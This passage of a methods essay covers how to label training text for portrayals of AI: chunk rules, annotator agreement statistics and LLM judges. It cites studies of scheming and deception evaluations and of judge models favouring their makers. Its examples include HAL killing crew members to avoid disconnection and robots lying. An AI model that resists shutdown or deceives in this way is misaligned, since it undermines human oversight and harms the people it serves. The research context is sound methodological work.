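It also reads only the first chunks of a long document, up to a fixed number. The example code for a Hugging Face classifier of educational quality scores one chunk from the top of a document and one from the bottom, then keeps the higher score. Both shortcuts are reasonable for measuring quality, since the opening of a textbook is usually a fair guide to the rest. But they would miss a passage about AI in the middle of a long document, such as a discussion of a robot an hour into a long podcast transcript.

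### How errors grow with length

Under the worst-chunk rule, a long document gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of irrelevant chunks, and its errors are independent, an irrelevant document with *n* chunks has this chance of a false alarm:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a false positive rate of 0.1% per chunk, the rate for a 40-chunk document is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. For a book of 400 chunks, it is 33%. Keeping the rate for 40-chunk documents at 0.1% would require a per-chunk rate of about 0.0025%.

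Real errors tend to cluster, which reduces the effect. A classifier that misclassifies one page of a manual for robot mowers will probably misclassify others. If every false positive fell in a document where all 40 chunks were wrong, the false-positive rate for documents would stay at 0.1%. To find out where a classifier falls between independent and fully clustered errors, researchers have to measure errors on whole documents of different lengths.

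By the same arithmetic, this rule also improves recall. If the classifier catches 80% of relevant chunks, a story with three of them has a 99.2% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.2³), while the podcast, with only one, has an 80% chance. Most of the documents the rule misses are therefore ones that mention the subject briefly.

EleutherAI used the worst-chunk rule in *Deep Ignorance*, removing a document if its classifier for hazardous biology scored any chunk above the threshold. This rule suits a filter that needs high recall. Most of the pretraining documents probably didn't need splitting, because they averaged about 1,200 tokens and the classifier could read 8,192 at once. A classifier limited to 512 tokens would have to split far more of them.

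A majority rule flags a document only if more than half of its chunks are labelled relevant. With independent errors at a rate of 0.1% per chunk, it would almost never flag an irrelevant 40-chunk document, but it would miss every relevant document in which the AI appears in less than half the text.

### When most of the labels are only roughly right

Shares and averages can rank documents well even when many of the individual labels are wrong. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, trained classifiers to label each sentence of a party manifesto as left, right or other, then placed the whole manifesto on a scale from −1 to +1:

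score = (right − left) ÷ (right + left + other)

The "Other" label dominated the training data, and the classifier mislabelled more than 30% of the sentences that belonged to either side. Yet its ranking of 147 manifestos correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from human labels. The scores generally had the correct sign but were too close to zero.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A manifesto with 300 right-wing sentences, 100 left-wing ones and 600 others has a score of 0.20. If the classifier moves 30% of each side into "other", the counts become 210, 70 and 720, and the score falls to 0.14. As long as the scores of other manifestos shrink by a similar proportion, their order stays the same.

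Someone could rank novels this way by how much of their text shows a hostile AI. The ranking might be good, but the shares would be underestimates, so they couldn't support a statement such as "4% of this novel shows a hostile AI". The ranking would also be less accurate if the classifier missed a larger share of these passages in some kinds of novel than in others.

Golub and Padó also scored large chunks directly and averaged the results. One model that did this reached a correlation of 0.84, and chunk size made little difference. But a manifesto is written to support one party throughout, so almost any chunk is informative, whereas most chunks of the podcast contain no information about AI.

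In texts where only a few sentences matter, equal votes can give the wrong answer. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Count Evidence, Not Sentences*, studied long social media posts that mix background, quotations and concessions with a few sentences of opinion. A language model estimated the probability of each label for every sentence. The team then gave each sentence a weight based on the model's certainty:

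weight = 1 − *H* ÷ log *K*

Here *K* is the number of possible labels and *H* is the entropy, which is highest when the model gives every label the same probability. Each sentence adds its weight times log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) to a label's total, where *p* is the label's probability.

Suppose ten sentences in a story each have a 55% probability of showing an aligned AI, and one has a 95% probability of showing a misaligned AI. A majority vote labels the story "aligned", ten to one. Averaging the probabilities also favours "aligned", by 50.5% to 49.5%. With the weights, the ten uncertain sentences contribute about 0.015 in total towards "aligned" and the other sentence contributes 2.1 towards "misaligned", so the label is "misaligned".

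Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 8,358 posts labelled for their position on subjects such as economics and technology. Taking a simple vote across sentence labels did not consistently beat having the model label the whole post. The weighted rule was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the best of the other methods, but the gains varied. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger open models, gained less than a point on five of the six Chinese subjects.

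The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the team had used AI agents to rewrite ambiguous posts to make their positions explicit. A model can also be confident and wrong. If it is 99% sure that the cupcake recipe shows a murderous robot, the weighting makes that mistake count for more.

### Passages about AI in annual reports

Two recent studies worked with passages about AI instead of whole documents. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, studied how British companies write about AI. An annual report can run to hundreds of pages with only a paragraph on the subject, so a label for the whole report would hide most of what they were looking for.

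They processed 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK, published between 2020 and early 2026. First, a keyword filter searched for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "OpenAI". It matched "AI" only in capitals, to avoid "Chairman" and "Shanghai". They kept each match with the two paragraphs before it and the two after it, which produced 24,189 passages.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then labelled the passages in two stages. In the first, it gave each passage every label that applied: the company uses AI, AI poses a risk, a named supplier provides the AI, AI has already caused harm, or the passage mentions AI only in general terms. The label "none" marked passages that weren't about AI. In the second stage, it sorted uses, risks and suppliers into finer categories and rated how specific each passage was.

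Jaworski and Sutton checked the first stage against human labels on 474 passages from 30 reports.

| Label | Passages with this label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 147 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Risk from AI | 101 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Supplier | 33 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| General | 159 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| None | 165 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The judge rarely missed a label but often added one that didn't belong. The "none" row also shows that 165 of the 474 passages that passed the keyword filter (35%) were not about AI. Recall was measured only on passages that passed the filter, so it doesn't account for those the filter missed, such as a report that calls its AI "intelligent systems".

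The human labels are not fully independent of the judge. One person made them, then reviewed every disagreement with the judge and sometimes changed their own label. Nobody reviewed the cases where both had made the same mistake, so the true error rates are probably somewhat higher than measured.

The judge also marked 40 of the 474 passages as describing harm that AI had already caused, and it was wrong every time. Only nine passages in the full collection have that label, but there would be about 2,000 at the validation set's rate. The judge or its instructions probably changed between the two runs, so the table may not describe the published labels exactly.

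### From passages back to reports

Jaworski and Sutton counted a report as mentioning a risk from AI if at least one of its passages was labelled as doing so, which is equivalent to the worst-chunk rule. By this measure, the share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

Passage errors accumulate here too. The figures in the table imply that the judge wrongly found a risk in about 5.8% of the passages without one. If errors are independent, a report with ten passages about AI and no mention of risk has a 45% chance of being wrongly labelled as mentioning one. As companies write more about AI, their reports have more passages for the judge to mislabel, which could account for part of the rise. This is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because counting only reports with a passage that explicitly names AI as the cause of a risk still gives 30.3% for 2025.

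Each company report received the specificity rating that was most common among its passages, with ties going to the higher rating. A "boilerplate" passage could appear in any company's report, a "moderate" one names a particular area of risk, and a "substantive" one also describes a mechanism and concrete measures. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were rated substantive on AI risk.

The paper describes this as the share of reports that contain substantive disclosure, but a report with one detailed passage and two moderate ones counts as moderate. The share with at least one substantive passage is therefore at least 4.3%. A company can also lower its own rating by adding vague remarks about AI to a report with one good paragraph. Labelling each report by its best chunk, the counterpart of the worst-chunk rule, would measure the share more directly.

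Anyone who labels passages should therefore store each passage's label and position. They can then use any of these rules to produce a document label later, but they couldn't tell from a document label alone which passage led to it.

### What a window leaves out

A window is the stretch of text that researchers keep around a keyword. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a narrow window to find the topics in public discussion of AI. They collected 371,312 newspaper articles containing terms such as "chatbot" and "autonomous vehicle", but analysed only text within two sentences of such a term. This cut the average article from 789 words to 84.

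When they repeated the analysis with complete articles, the results were similar but included fewer topics specific to AI. The window had mainly removed text on other subjects. That is good evidence for using one to find topics, but how an AI behaves may depend on sentences much further away. Consider this invented scene:

> The robot locked the nursery door and took the key. Mrs Lund hammered on the wood. Nobody answered. Smoke was already coming up the stairs. The robot carried the twins out through the window, one under each arm, and went back for the dog.

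A window of two sentences on either side of "robot" ends at "Nobody answered". A judge reading only this window would see a machine shutting children in a room and would probably label it misaligned. The rescue comes two sentences later, in text that refers to the robot only as "it".

In a novel, an author may use the word "robot" once, in chapter one, and call the character Marlow from then on. For *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025), annotators followed characters through three complete French novels by marking every pronoun, name and descriptive phrase for a character and linking those that referred to the same one. Software can attempt this, but the process is noisy and takes a lot of computation on whole books, so *GraphLit* (2026) grouped variants of each character's name instead. A similar shortcut would be to find the name of the character described as a "robot" and search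 for that as well, which would find passages that mention Marlow by name but miss those that only say "it".

Labelling a passage without the rest of its document can also hide irony. For example, a satirical column may say in its headline that a toaster wrote it, then never mention the joke again in 800 words. A passage from the middle would seem to be a machine's sincere demand for the right to vote.

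Context can also change how people label short texts. In *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people put links in social media posts, five workers labelled two tweets again after seeing part of the surrounding conversation. Their labels changed, and the researchers considered the new ones more accurate. Two tweets are very little evidence, though, and the workers still split three to two on one of them.

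Wider windows also have drawbacks. Two paragraphs on either side of a keyword may include a risk that has nothing to do with AI, and Jaworski and Sutton had to instruct their judge not to connect the risk to AI merely because the two appeared close together. Longer texts are also harder for people to label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of a text and found that only length was significantly linked to disagreement between human labellers.

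One compromise is to show the judge plenty of context but highlight the passage it should label. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, suggests having labellers mark the exact words that carry an evaluation instead of labelling whole sentences. In the nursery scene, a judge would have to mark both the locked door and the rescue, which would show whether it had connected the two.

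### Shares of documents and shares of text

The unit of labelling also affects any statement about how common something is. Suppose a corpus contains 990 web pages of 1,000 tokens each, none of them about AI, and ten podcast transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, every one with 400 tokens about a killer robot.

| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a killer robot | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
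| Tokens in those documents | 200,000 ÷ 1,190,000 | 16.8% |
| Tokens about the robot | 4,000 ÷ 1,190,000 | 0.34% |

All three figures are correct. The first helps estimate how many pages someone would have to review, and the second shows how much text a document filter would remove. The third is closest to the amount of text about killer robots that a model is trained on, and it can only be calculated from passage labels.

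Differences this large occur in real collections because a few long documents can hold much of the text. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) analysed 7.9 million PDF files from a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. Half of all the tokens were in 3.02% of the files with any text. Files of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the collection but 53.5% of its text, while files of three pages or fewer made up 46.2% of the collection and 6.5% of its text.

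Long files are also the most likely to be incomplete. Until March 2025, Common Crawl stored only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. That limit truncated 23% of the PDFs, which held 63% of the text. The new limit of five mebibytes would still truncate 5.9% of the same files, which hold 30.2% of the text. Truncated PDFs often yield no text, so an audit of a crawl could miss many long reports and books about AI even if its document count looked nearly complete.

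Foppiano recommends reporting both document and token shares. PDFs are an extreme case because their lengths vary more than those of ordinary web pages, but the two shares can also differ widely for web pages. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) report that academic research made up 60% of the German-language web pages in their collection from German academic websites, but 83% of the tokens.

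They made a similar comparison for unsafe content, from mildly concerning to illegal, in FineWeb2, a general web corpus. About 4% of its German documents were labelled unsafe, but these held 32.8 billion of the 381.5 billion tokens, or 8.6%. Unsafe pages may be longer, but a long page is also more likely to contain at least one passage that gets it labelled unsafe. The 8.6% also includes all the harmless text on those pages.

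The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used probably has the same bias, since its word pairs match by chance more often in long documents. It removed 9.30% of documents and probably a larger share of tokens.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford's filter for medical text can act on units as small as individual tokens, so it could remove the sentence about knee surgery from an article about a footballer and keep the rest.

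The experiments tested two ways of filtering out medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens it reads. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

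Labelling tokens by hand would be extremely slow, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They kept 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second condition lets the label spread from "catheter" to the whole of "insert the catheter".

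They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, because the meaning of a word like "virus" may depend on what comes after it. Its F1 on web pages was 0.894. In a simpler method that worked almost as well, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token inherited the label.

Filtering tokens removed medical ability with less loss of related knowledge, such as biology, than filtering documents. The advantage was greatest for the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-removal model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtering model. The document classifier had the higher F1, at 0.941, so the smaller unit of filtering probably explains the result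 better than label quality does.

Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to stories about misaligned AI, but didn't test this. In principle, a token filter could hide the lighthouse robot's lie and keep both the cycling and any comment on why the lie was wrong. But choosing the tokens would be harder than in medicine, because "The radio's broken" contains no specialist vocabulary and would be harmless in a story about a faulty radio. If the filter masked only those words, the model would still learn to predict the lie's consequences, including the keeper's nine years in the lighthouse.

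## When annotators disagree about how AI is portrayed

Precision, recall and F1 treat the human label as correct. But people often label the same text differently, and when two people disagree, a classifier can't match both. Researchers therefore have several people independently label some of the same pages, and measure how well they agree before using their labels to score a classifier.

### Correcting agreement for chance

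Raw agreement is the share of pages to which two people give the same label. It can be high by luck. Two people who each call a random 5% of pages "misaligned" will agree on about 90% of pages without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions that annotator actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

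In this made-up example, Ana and Ben label 200 pages from a science-fiction site and 200 from the general web.

| | Science-fiction site | General web |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "misaligned" | 80 | 4 |
| Only Ana does | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben does | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 100 | 176 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50.5% | 87.0% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

On the general web, each annotator uses "misaligned" for 14 of 200 pages, or 7%. Expected agreement is 0.07² + 0.93², or 87.0%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. The annotators disagree about 20 pages in each collection. That is a good result on the science-fiction site, where random labelling would produce about 99 disagreements, but a poor one on the general web, where it would produce about 26.

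The low kappa reflects a real problem, because Ana and Ben agree on only four of the 24 general web pages that either of them flagged. Measured against Ana's labels, Ben's F1 is 0.29 on the general web and 0.89 on the science-fiction site. But kappa is unstable when a category is rare. If Ana also flagged five of the pages that only Ben had flagged, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.51 on the general web, but only from 0.80 to 0.85 on the science-fiction site.

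The same thing happens with real labels. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.92 for one kind of chatbot failure, but 99% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for another. The second pair of figures implies that about 98% agreement was expected by chance, so that failure must have been very rare.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

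α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same page that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if all the labels were paired at random. Ana and Ben's 400 labels for the general web consist of 28 "misaligned" and 372 others, so expected disagreement is 2 × 28 × 372 ÷ (400 × 399), or 0.131. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.131, or 0.23, almost the same as kappa.

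Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also count a disagreement between "none" and "serious" harm as worse than one between "none" and "minor". Weighted kappa does the same for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups. All of these coefficients tend to fall when a category is rare.

### How well people agree about AI

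Both of the large Reddit studies, one on stance and one on toxicity and its targets, had three people label a sample.

Other studies come closer to judging how an AI behaves. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts score posts for evidence of scheming. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists in AI deception labelled a model's responses in 600 scenarios. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) recruited 247 people online to look for persuasion, deception and coercion in transcripts of AI systems interacting.

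| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | Stance, 150 posts | α = 0.71 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Toxicity, 382 posts from combative communities | Fleiss' κ = 0.69 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Target, posts all three called toxic | Fleiss' κ = 0.78 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Scheming score, 52 posts | Weighted κ = 0.70 |
| *DECOR* | Deceptive responses, by subject area | κ = 0.55 to 0.93 |
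| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Four yes-or-no flags, 53 transcripts | κ = 0.27 |

Researchers often call values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" agreement, but the average can hide differences between annotators. Pairs of annotators had alphas of 0.67 to 0.77 in the stance study and kappas of 0.60 to 0.83 in the toxicity study. The 0.78 for targets also overstates agreement, because it leaves out every post whose toxicity the annotators disagreed about.

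For the general AI communities, Zhang and colleagues report only the raw agreement on toxicity, 97.7%, because toxic posts were too rare there for a stable coefficient. That is only 1.2 percentage points higher than chance. People found 1.8% of those posts toxic, and two people who each labelled a random 1.8% as toxic would agree on 96.5% of the posts.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues settled disagreements by taking the majority label. Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled all the posts separately, met to discuss difficult cases and refine the target categories, then resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion. A vote is quick and keeps each person's judgment independent, but two people who make the same mistake will outvote the one who read carefully. Discussion can catch the mistake, although a confident colleague may also talk the others out of a correct label. The published kappa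 describes the labels from before the discussion, so it doesn't measure the reliability of the final labels.

### Four causes of disagreement

A low kappa doesn't reveal why people disagreed. There are four common causes, each with its own test.

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | The same person gives a different answer on a second reading |
| Vague codebook | The labels converge once someone adds a rule |
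| Ambiguous text | Careful people who share the rule stay split, and can point to evidence on both sides |
| Differing beliefs | The same people take the same side on page after page |

A vague codebook is the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with detailed rulebooks, one of them more than 300 lines long. Pairs of judge models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 chatbot conversations when they used the one-paragraph definitions. The most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 of every 1,000 when they used the rulebooks.

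People benefited less from the detail. When three annotators applied the rulebook for non-violent crime to a different set of conversations, they were not unanimous on 30% of them, compared with 8% for three judge models. Some annotators had filed conversations under a neighbouring category, or flagged a death threat that had no identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda argue that nobody can keep so many rules in mind. Consistent labels can still be wrong, however, since annotators who followed a rule that every robot is misaligned would agree perfectly.

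HAL 9000 shows how several causes can combine. In *2001*, HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew after learning that two astronauts may disconnect it. Viewers have explained this as self-preservation, loyalty to the mission or a malfunction. Here are three invented sentences from pages about the film:

> HAL panics when the crew plan to unplug it, and starts killing.

> HAL had orders to protect the mission, and it did.

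> Was HAL evil, or just broken?

The first sentence is easy to label as misaligned. Annotators using the depiction codebook could disagree about the second. One may apply the rule that an AI is misaligned if it attacks people on its own initiative, even for a good cause, while another may decide that HAL was only following orders. This disagreement comes from a gap in the codebook, and adding a rule that an order to reach a goal doesn't count as an order to kill for it would settle it.

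The third sentence doesn't say what HAL wanted, so no rule can settle it, and the right label is "unclear". But an annotator who has seen the sequel, which reveals that officials told HAL to lie to the crew, might answer from memory. The annotation guide for *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for scheming in AI agents, tells annotators to use only the evidence in the sample, not to assume motives beyond what it shows, and to mark ambiguous cases with a comment.

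A model that refuses an order raises a different problem:

> The landlord told the building's AI to turn off the heating in flat 9 until the tenant paid. It refused, and told him why.

One annotator may think the landlord is the legitimate user and the AI should obey him. Another may think cutting off a tenant's heat is harmful, which makes the order illegitimate and the refusal aligned. Both have read the passage correctly, but they disagree about what landlords may do and how much discretion an AI should have. Shaffer Shane and colleagues avoid part of this problem by not counting a refusal as scheming if it matches the developer's intent, but annotators can seldom tell from a web page what the developer intended.

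Experts can disagree in the same way. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), three reviewers rated how well published experiments measure what they are meant to measure. For one experiment on strategic deception, each reviewer gave a different rating.

### Do annotators' opinions of AI affect their labels?

Someone who fears AI would probably be quicker to see scheming in an ambiguous story, but no published study appears to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

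In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had suggested for tables of emissions data. Those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected the suggestions more often. They were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct labels. The comparison covers fewer than half of the annotators, because the rest hadn't taken the attitude survey. By contrast, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic link between people's attitudes to AI and their success at recognising AI-written text.

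People seem to judge an act differently when an AI is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave participants stories in which a person and an AI together hacked bank accounts. When one told the other to hack the accounts, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the instruction or carried it out. When one told the other only to make money and the other chose to do it by hacking, participants blamed the hacker more, whether human or AI. Annotators with such intuitions could easily disagree about whether a person in a story directed the harm.

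The toxicity labels offer only an analogy. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators each had at least three years' experience researching online toxicity, and all used the same definition of it. Their agreement still varied, with a kappa of 0.83 for one pair and 0.60 for another. The definition leaves room for personal standards, as does the question of whether a robot's lie was justified. But the figures don't show whether opinions of AI contributed to the gap.

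Researchers could cheaply test whether annotators' views about AI predict their labels by surveying the annotators and giving them all the same ambiguous stories to label. Until someone does this, it makes sense to recruit annotators with different views and record who gave each label.

### One label or a distribution of labels

Most projects reduce disagreement to a single label because a filter has to keep or delete each page, and precision and recall are calculated against one correct label. Much disagreement also comes from mistakes and gaps in the labelling rules, which a classifier shouldn't learn to reproduce. Berlin and Swanda go further and treat any disagreement between models as a sign that the definition needs work.

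Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep annotators' disagreement as data. Song and colleagues note in their survey that tasks such as judging humour or emotion often have no single correct answer. If six of ten annotators label a story about HAL "misaligned" and four don't, recording only the majority label makes the story look the same as one on which all ten agreed.

A vote among three people can also go wrong by chance. If the population would split 60 to 40 over a story's label, three random annotators have a 28% chance of being unanimous and a 35% chance of choosing the less popular label. Someone looking only at the final labels couldn't tell that the population was split.

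Training on a distribution requires only a small change. The classifier learns by minimising

−Σ *p* log *q*

where *p* is the share of people who chose a label, *q* is the probability the classifier gives it, and the sum runs over all labels. The result is lowest when *q* equals *p*. With a majority label, *p* is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty even on stories that divide people.

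The Learning with Disagreements competitions test such methods. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third competition, which had two tasks on four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each text, and the other was to predict the label a particular annotator would choose.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an account of one entry, explains the scoring. For yes-or-no labels, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 60 to 40 and a model predicts 90 to 10, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6. For rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes account of how far apart the ratings are. If half of the annotators call a robot's harm minor and half call it serious, the distance is 0.5 for a model that predicts "minor" for everyone and 1.5 for one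 that predicts "none".

In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave large language models examples of one person's labels and asked them to predict that person's label on a new text. This worked well, and combining the predictions for different people gave competitive label distributions. They also trained RoBERTa, a small encoder, directly on label distributions and considered the results promising. None of the competition's datasets was about portrayals of AI, so it is unknown whether either method could predict which annotators will sympathise with an AI character such as HAL.

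A judge model's uncertainty may be a poor substitute for asking several people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports this problem for emotion labels. If a judge gives a page 60% for "misaligned", that doesn't necessarily mean 60% of people would choose that label.

Keeping the full distribution of labels makes most sense after researchers have removed avoidable disagreement. If two annotators disagree because they skimmed a page, keeping both labels preserves a mistake. Once the rules are clear and someone has checked for slips, the remaining disagreements are more likely to come from the text itself or from the annotators' beliefs. Researchers can then publish every individual label, and anyone who needs a single label can take the majority.

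### Judge models as annotators

Fatigue doesn't affect a judge model, and the model tends to give the same document the same label each time. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran nine models three times each on the same 52 posts, weighted kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. This consistency doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can make the same mistake on every run.

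The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' combined score at 0.77, while the two experts agreed with each other at 0.70. This doesn't show the model was better than an expert. The combined score was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and averaging cancels out some of their individual errors, so it is easier to match than either expert's own score. The team also picked the best of nine models on those same posts, which can inflate the winner's score.

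A judge's labels can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the same conversations using different organisations' definitions. Switching definitions changed at most 20 labels per 1,000 for hate speech, but between 209 and 587 for non-violent crime, a much vaguer category. "Misaligned" is probably closer to non-violent crime in this respect, so a study that uses it should publish the exact prompt and report how much the results change under a reasonable alternative.

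Details outside a text can also affect how it is judged. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed only the named author of a text and found that a Claude judge scored texts 0.279 points higher when the named author was a rival company's model. On a text about chess, the difference was 0.77. A Gemini judge scored texts with rivals' names 0.175 points lower. These were scores for quality, but a byline such as "written by ChatGPT" might also affect how a judge labels a page about AI. Hiding the source would prevent that, but it would also make satire harder to recognise.

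Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of pages and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%, but if they are all wrong about the same pages, the vote is still wrong on 10%. Berlin and Swanda warn that models from one company share biases, so their agreement isn't evidence that a definition is clear. Even mixing companies may add little, since Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no pair of models that did better than Opus alone.

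### When a model can replace people

Researchers often justify using an LLM judge by reporting its kappa or F1 against human labels, but neither measure has an agreed passing score. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts that they have all labelled.

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana.
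2. For each text, check whether the judge or Ana agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share of successes is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of hiring people.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge does better than Ana on 16 of 100 pages, worse on 12 and equally well on 72. The judge then does at least as well as Ana on 88% of pages, and she does at least as well as the judge on 84%. With ε at 0.1, the test statistic is −2.64, and the judge beats Ana comfortably. With ε at 0, the statistic is −0.75, which could easily be due to chance. The result therefore depends on ε, which sets how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up to save money.

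Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed the test on nine of them. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several answers did not. With so many combinations, the best one benefits somewhat from luck, so a researcher should choose the model and prompt on one set of texts and run the test on another.

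The standard test works poorly for rare categories, because a judge that always answers "no" will match people almost perfectly. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for imbalanced labels like these. No version can detect a systematic error that the judge shares with all the annotators, because every version treats their collective view as the truth.

### Judging text about AI

A language model that labels stories about AI judges characters somewhat like itself, which might make it lenient or harsh. In the closest direct test, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used judge models to score how favourable each answer was.

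When writing answers, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own makers. On a scale where 1 would mean total partiality, the effect ranged from 0.036 for OpenAI to 0.148 for xAI. There was no evidence of this effect in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The judges showed no partiality when scoring answers, which didn't surprise Finke and Casper because the judges weren't told which model had written each answer. This is reassuring about whether judges favour their makers, but it is little evidence about whether a judge would excuse a fictional robot.

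Language models tend to favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries for real jobs. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimates by about 10%. The real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than the non-AI jobs they were matched with.

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B gave machine learning papers relatively higher quality scores than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did. At least one model must be biased, but the comparison can't show which. In both studies the models estimated worth, and a model that overrates AI jobs may still recognise when a document portrays a robot as lying.

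Swapping characters would test this more directly. In the story of the kitchen robot that lies to Mr Oduya about the salt, a researcher could replace the robot with a human carer and ask a judge whether the character deceived him. Fewer yes answers for the robot across hundreds of such pairs would show a bias towards AI. Naming the robot Claude in one version and ChatGPT in another would test for bias towards a particular company. People should label the same pairs, because they may also treat robots and carers differently.

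### Reference sets built from hard cases

Human labelling is expensive, so researchers may want to reserve it for texts that are difficult for models. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, did this when studying r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that debates whether pictures and videos are real or AI-generated. The study aimed to label the reasons people gave in 11,774 comments, such as a distorted hand or an implausible scene. Its reference set had 150 comments, 25 for each of six labels, all chosen because three language models had disagreed on that label.

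Such a set is useful for improving a codebook, but error rates measured on it don't apply to the whole collection. Suppose three models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pages, and a judge is wrong about 40% of those but only 2% of the rest. A reference set made entirely of disagreements would put its error rate at 40%, when the true rate is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

Hard cases also lower measures of human agreement. On Elmas's hard cases, two annotators' kappa ranged from 0.31, for whether a comment argued from the plausibility of the scene, to 0.86, for whether it discussed the picture or video at all. They would probably have agreed more often on ordinary comments.

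The selection also distorts comparisons between models. When three models split over a yes-or-no label, either one or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on the comments chosen for that label must fall between one third and two thirds, however accurate they are elsewhere. This limit does not apply to models that were not used in the selection, so they may look better by comparison than they are.

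Elmas also raised the scores by trying all 63 combinations of six models and keeping whichever scored best on the same 150 comments. For the main label, whether a comment called the media real or AI-made, a vote among four models reached a kappa of 0.675 against the human labels, compared with 0.641 for the best single model. Trying so many combinations could by itself produce a gap that small.

Reweighting can correct the error rate, but only if the reference set also includes some pages on which the models agreed. Without them, the 2% in the calculation above is unknown. It may not be zero, because all three models may mislabel the same satire as a real threat. Berlin and Swanda avoided this gap by sampling, for each category, 200 conversations that their system flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it classified as safe. They then weighted the results by how common each group was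 in the full collection.

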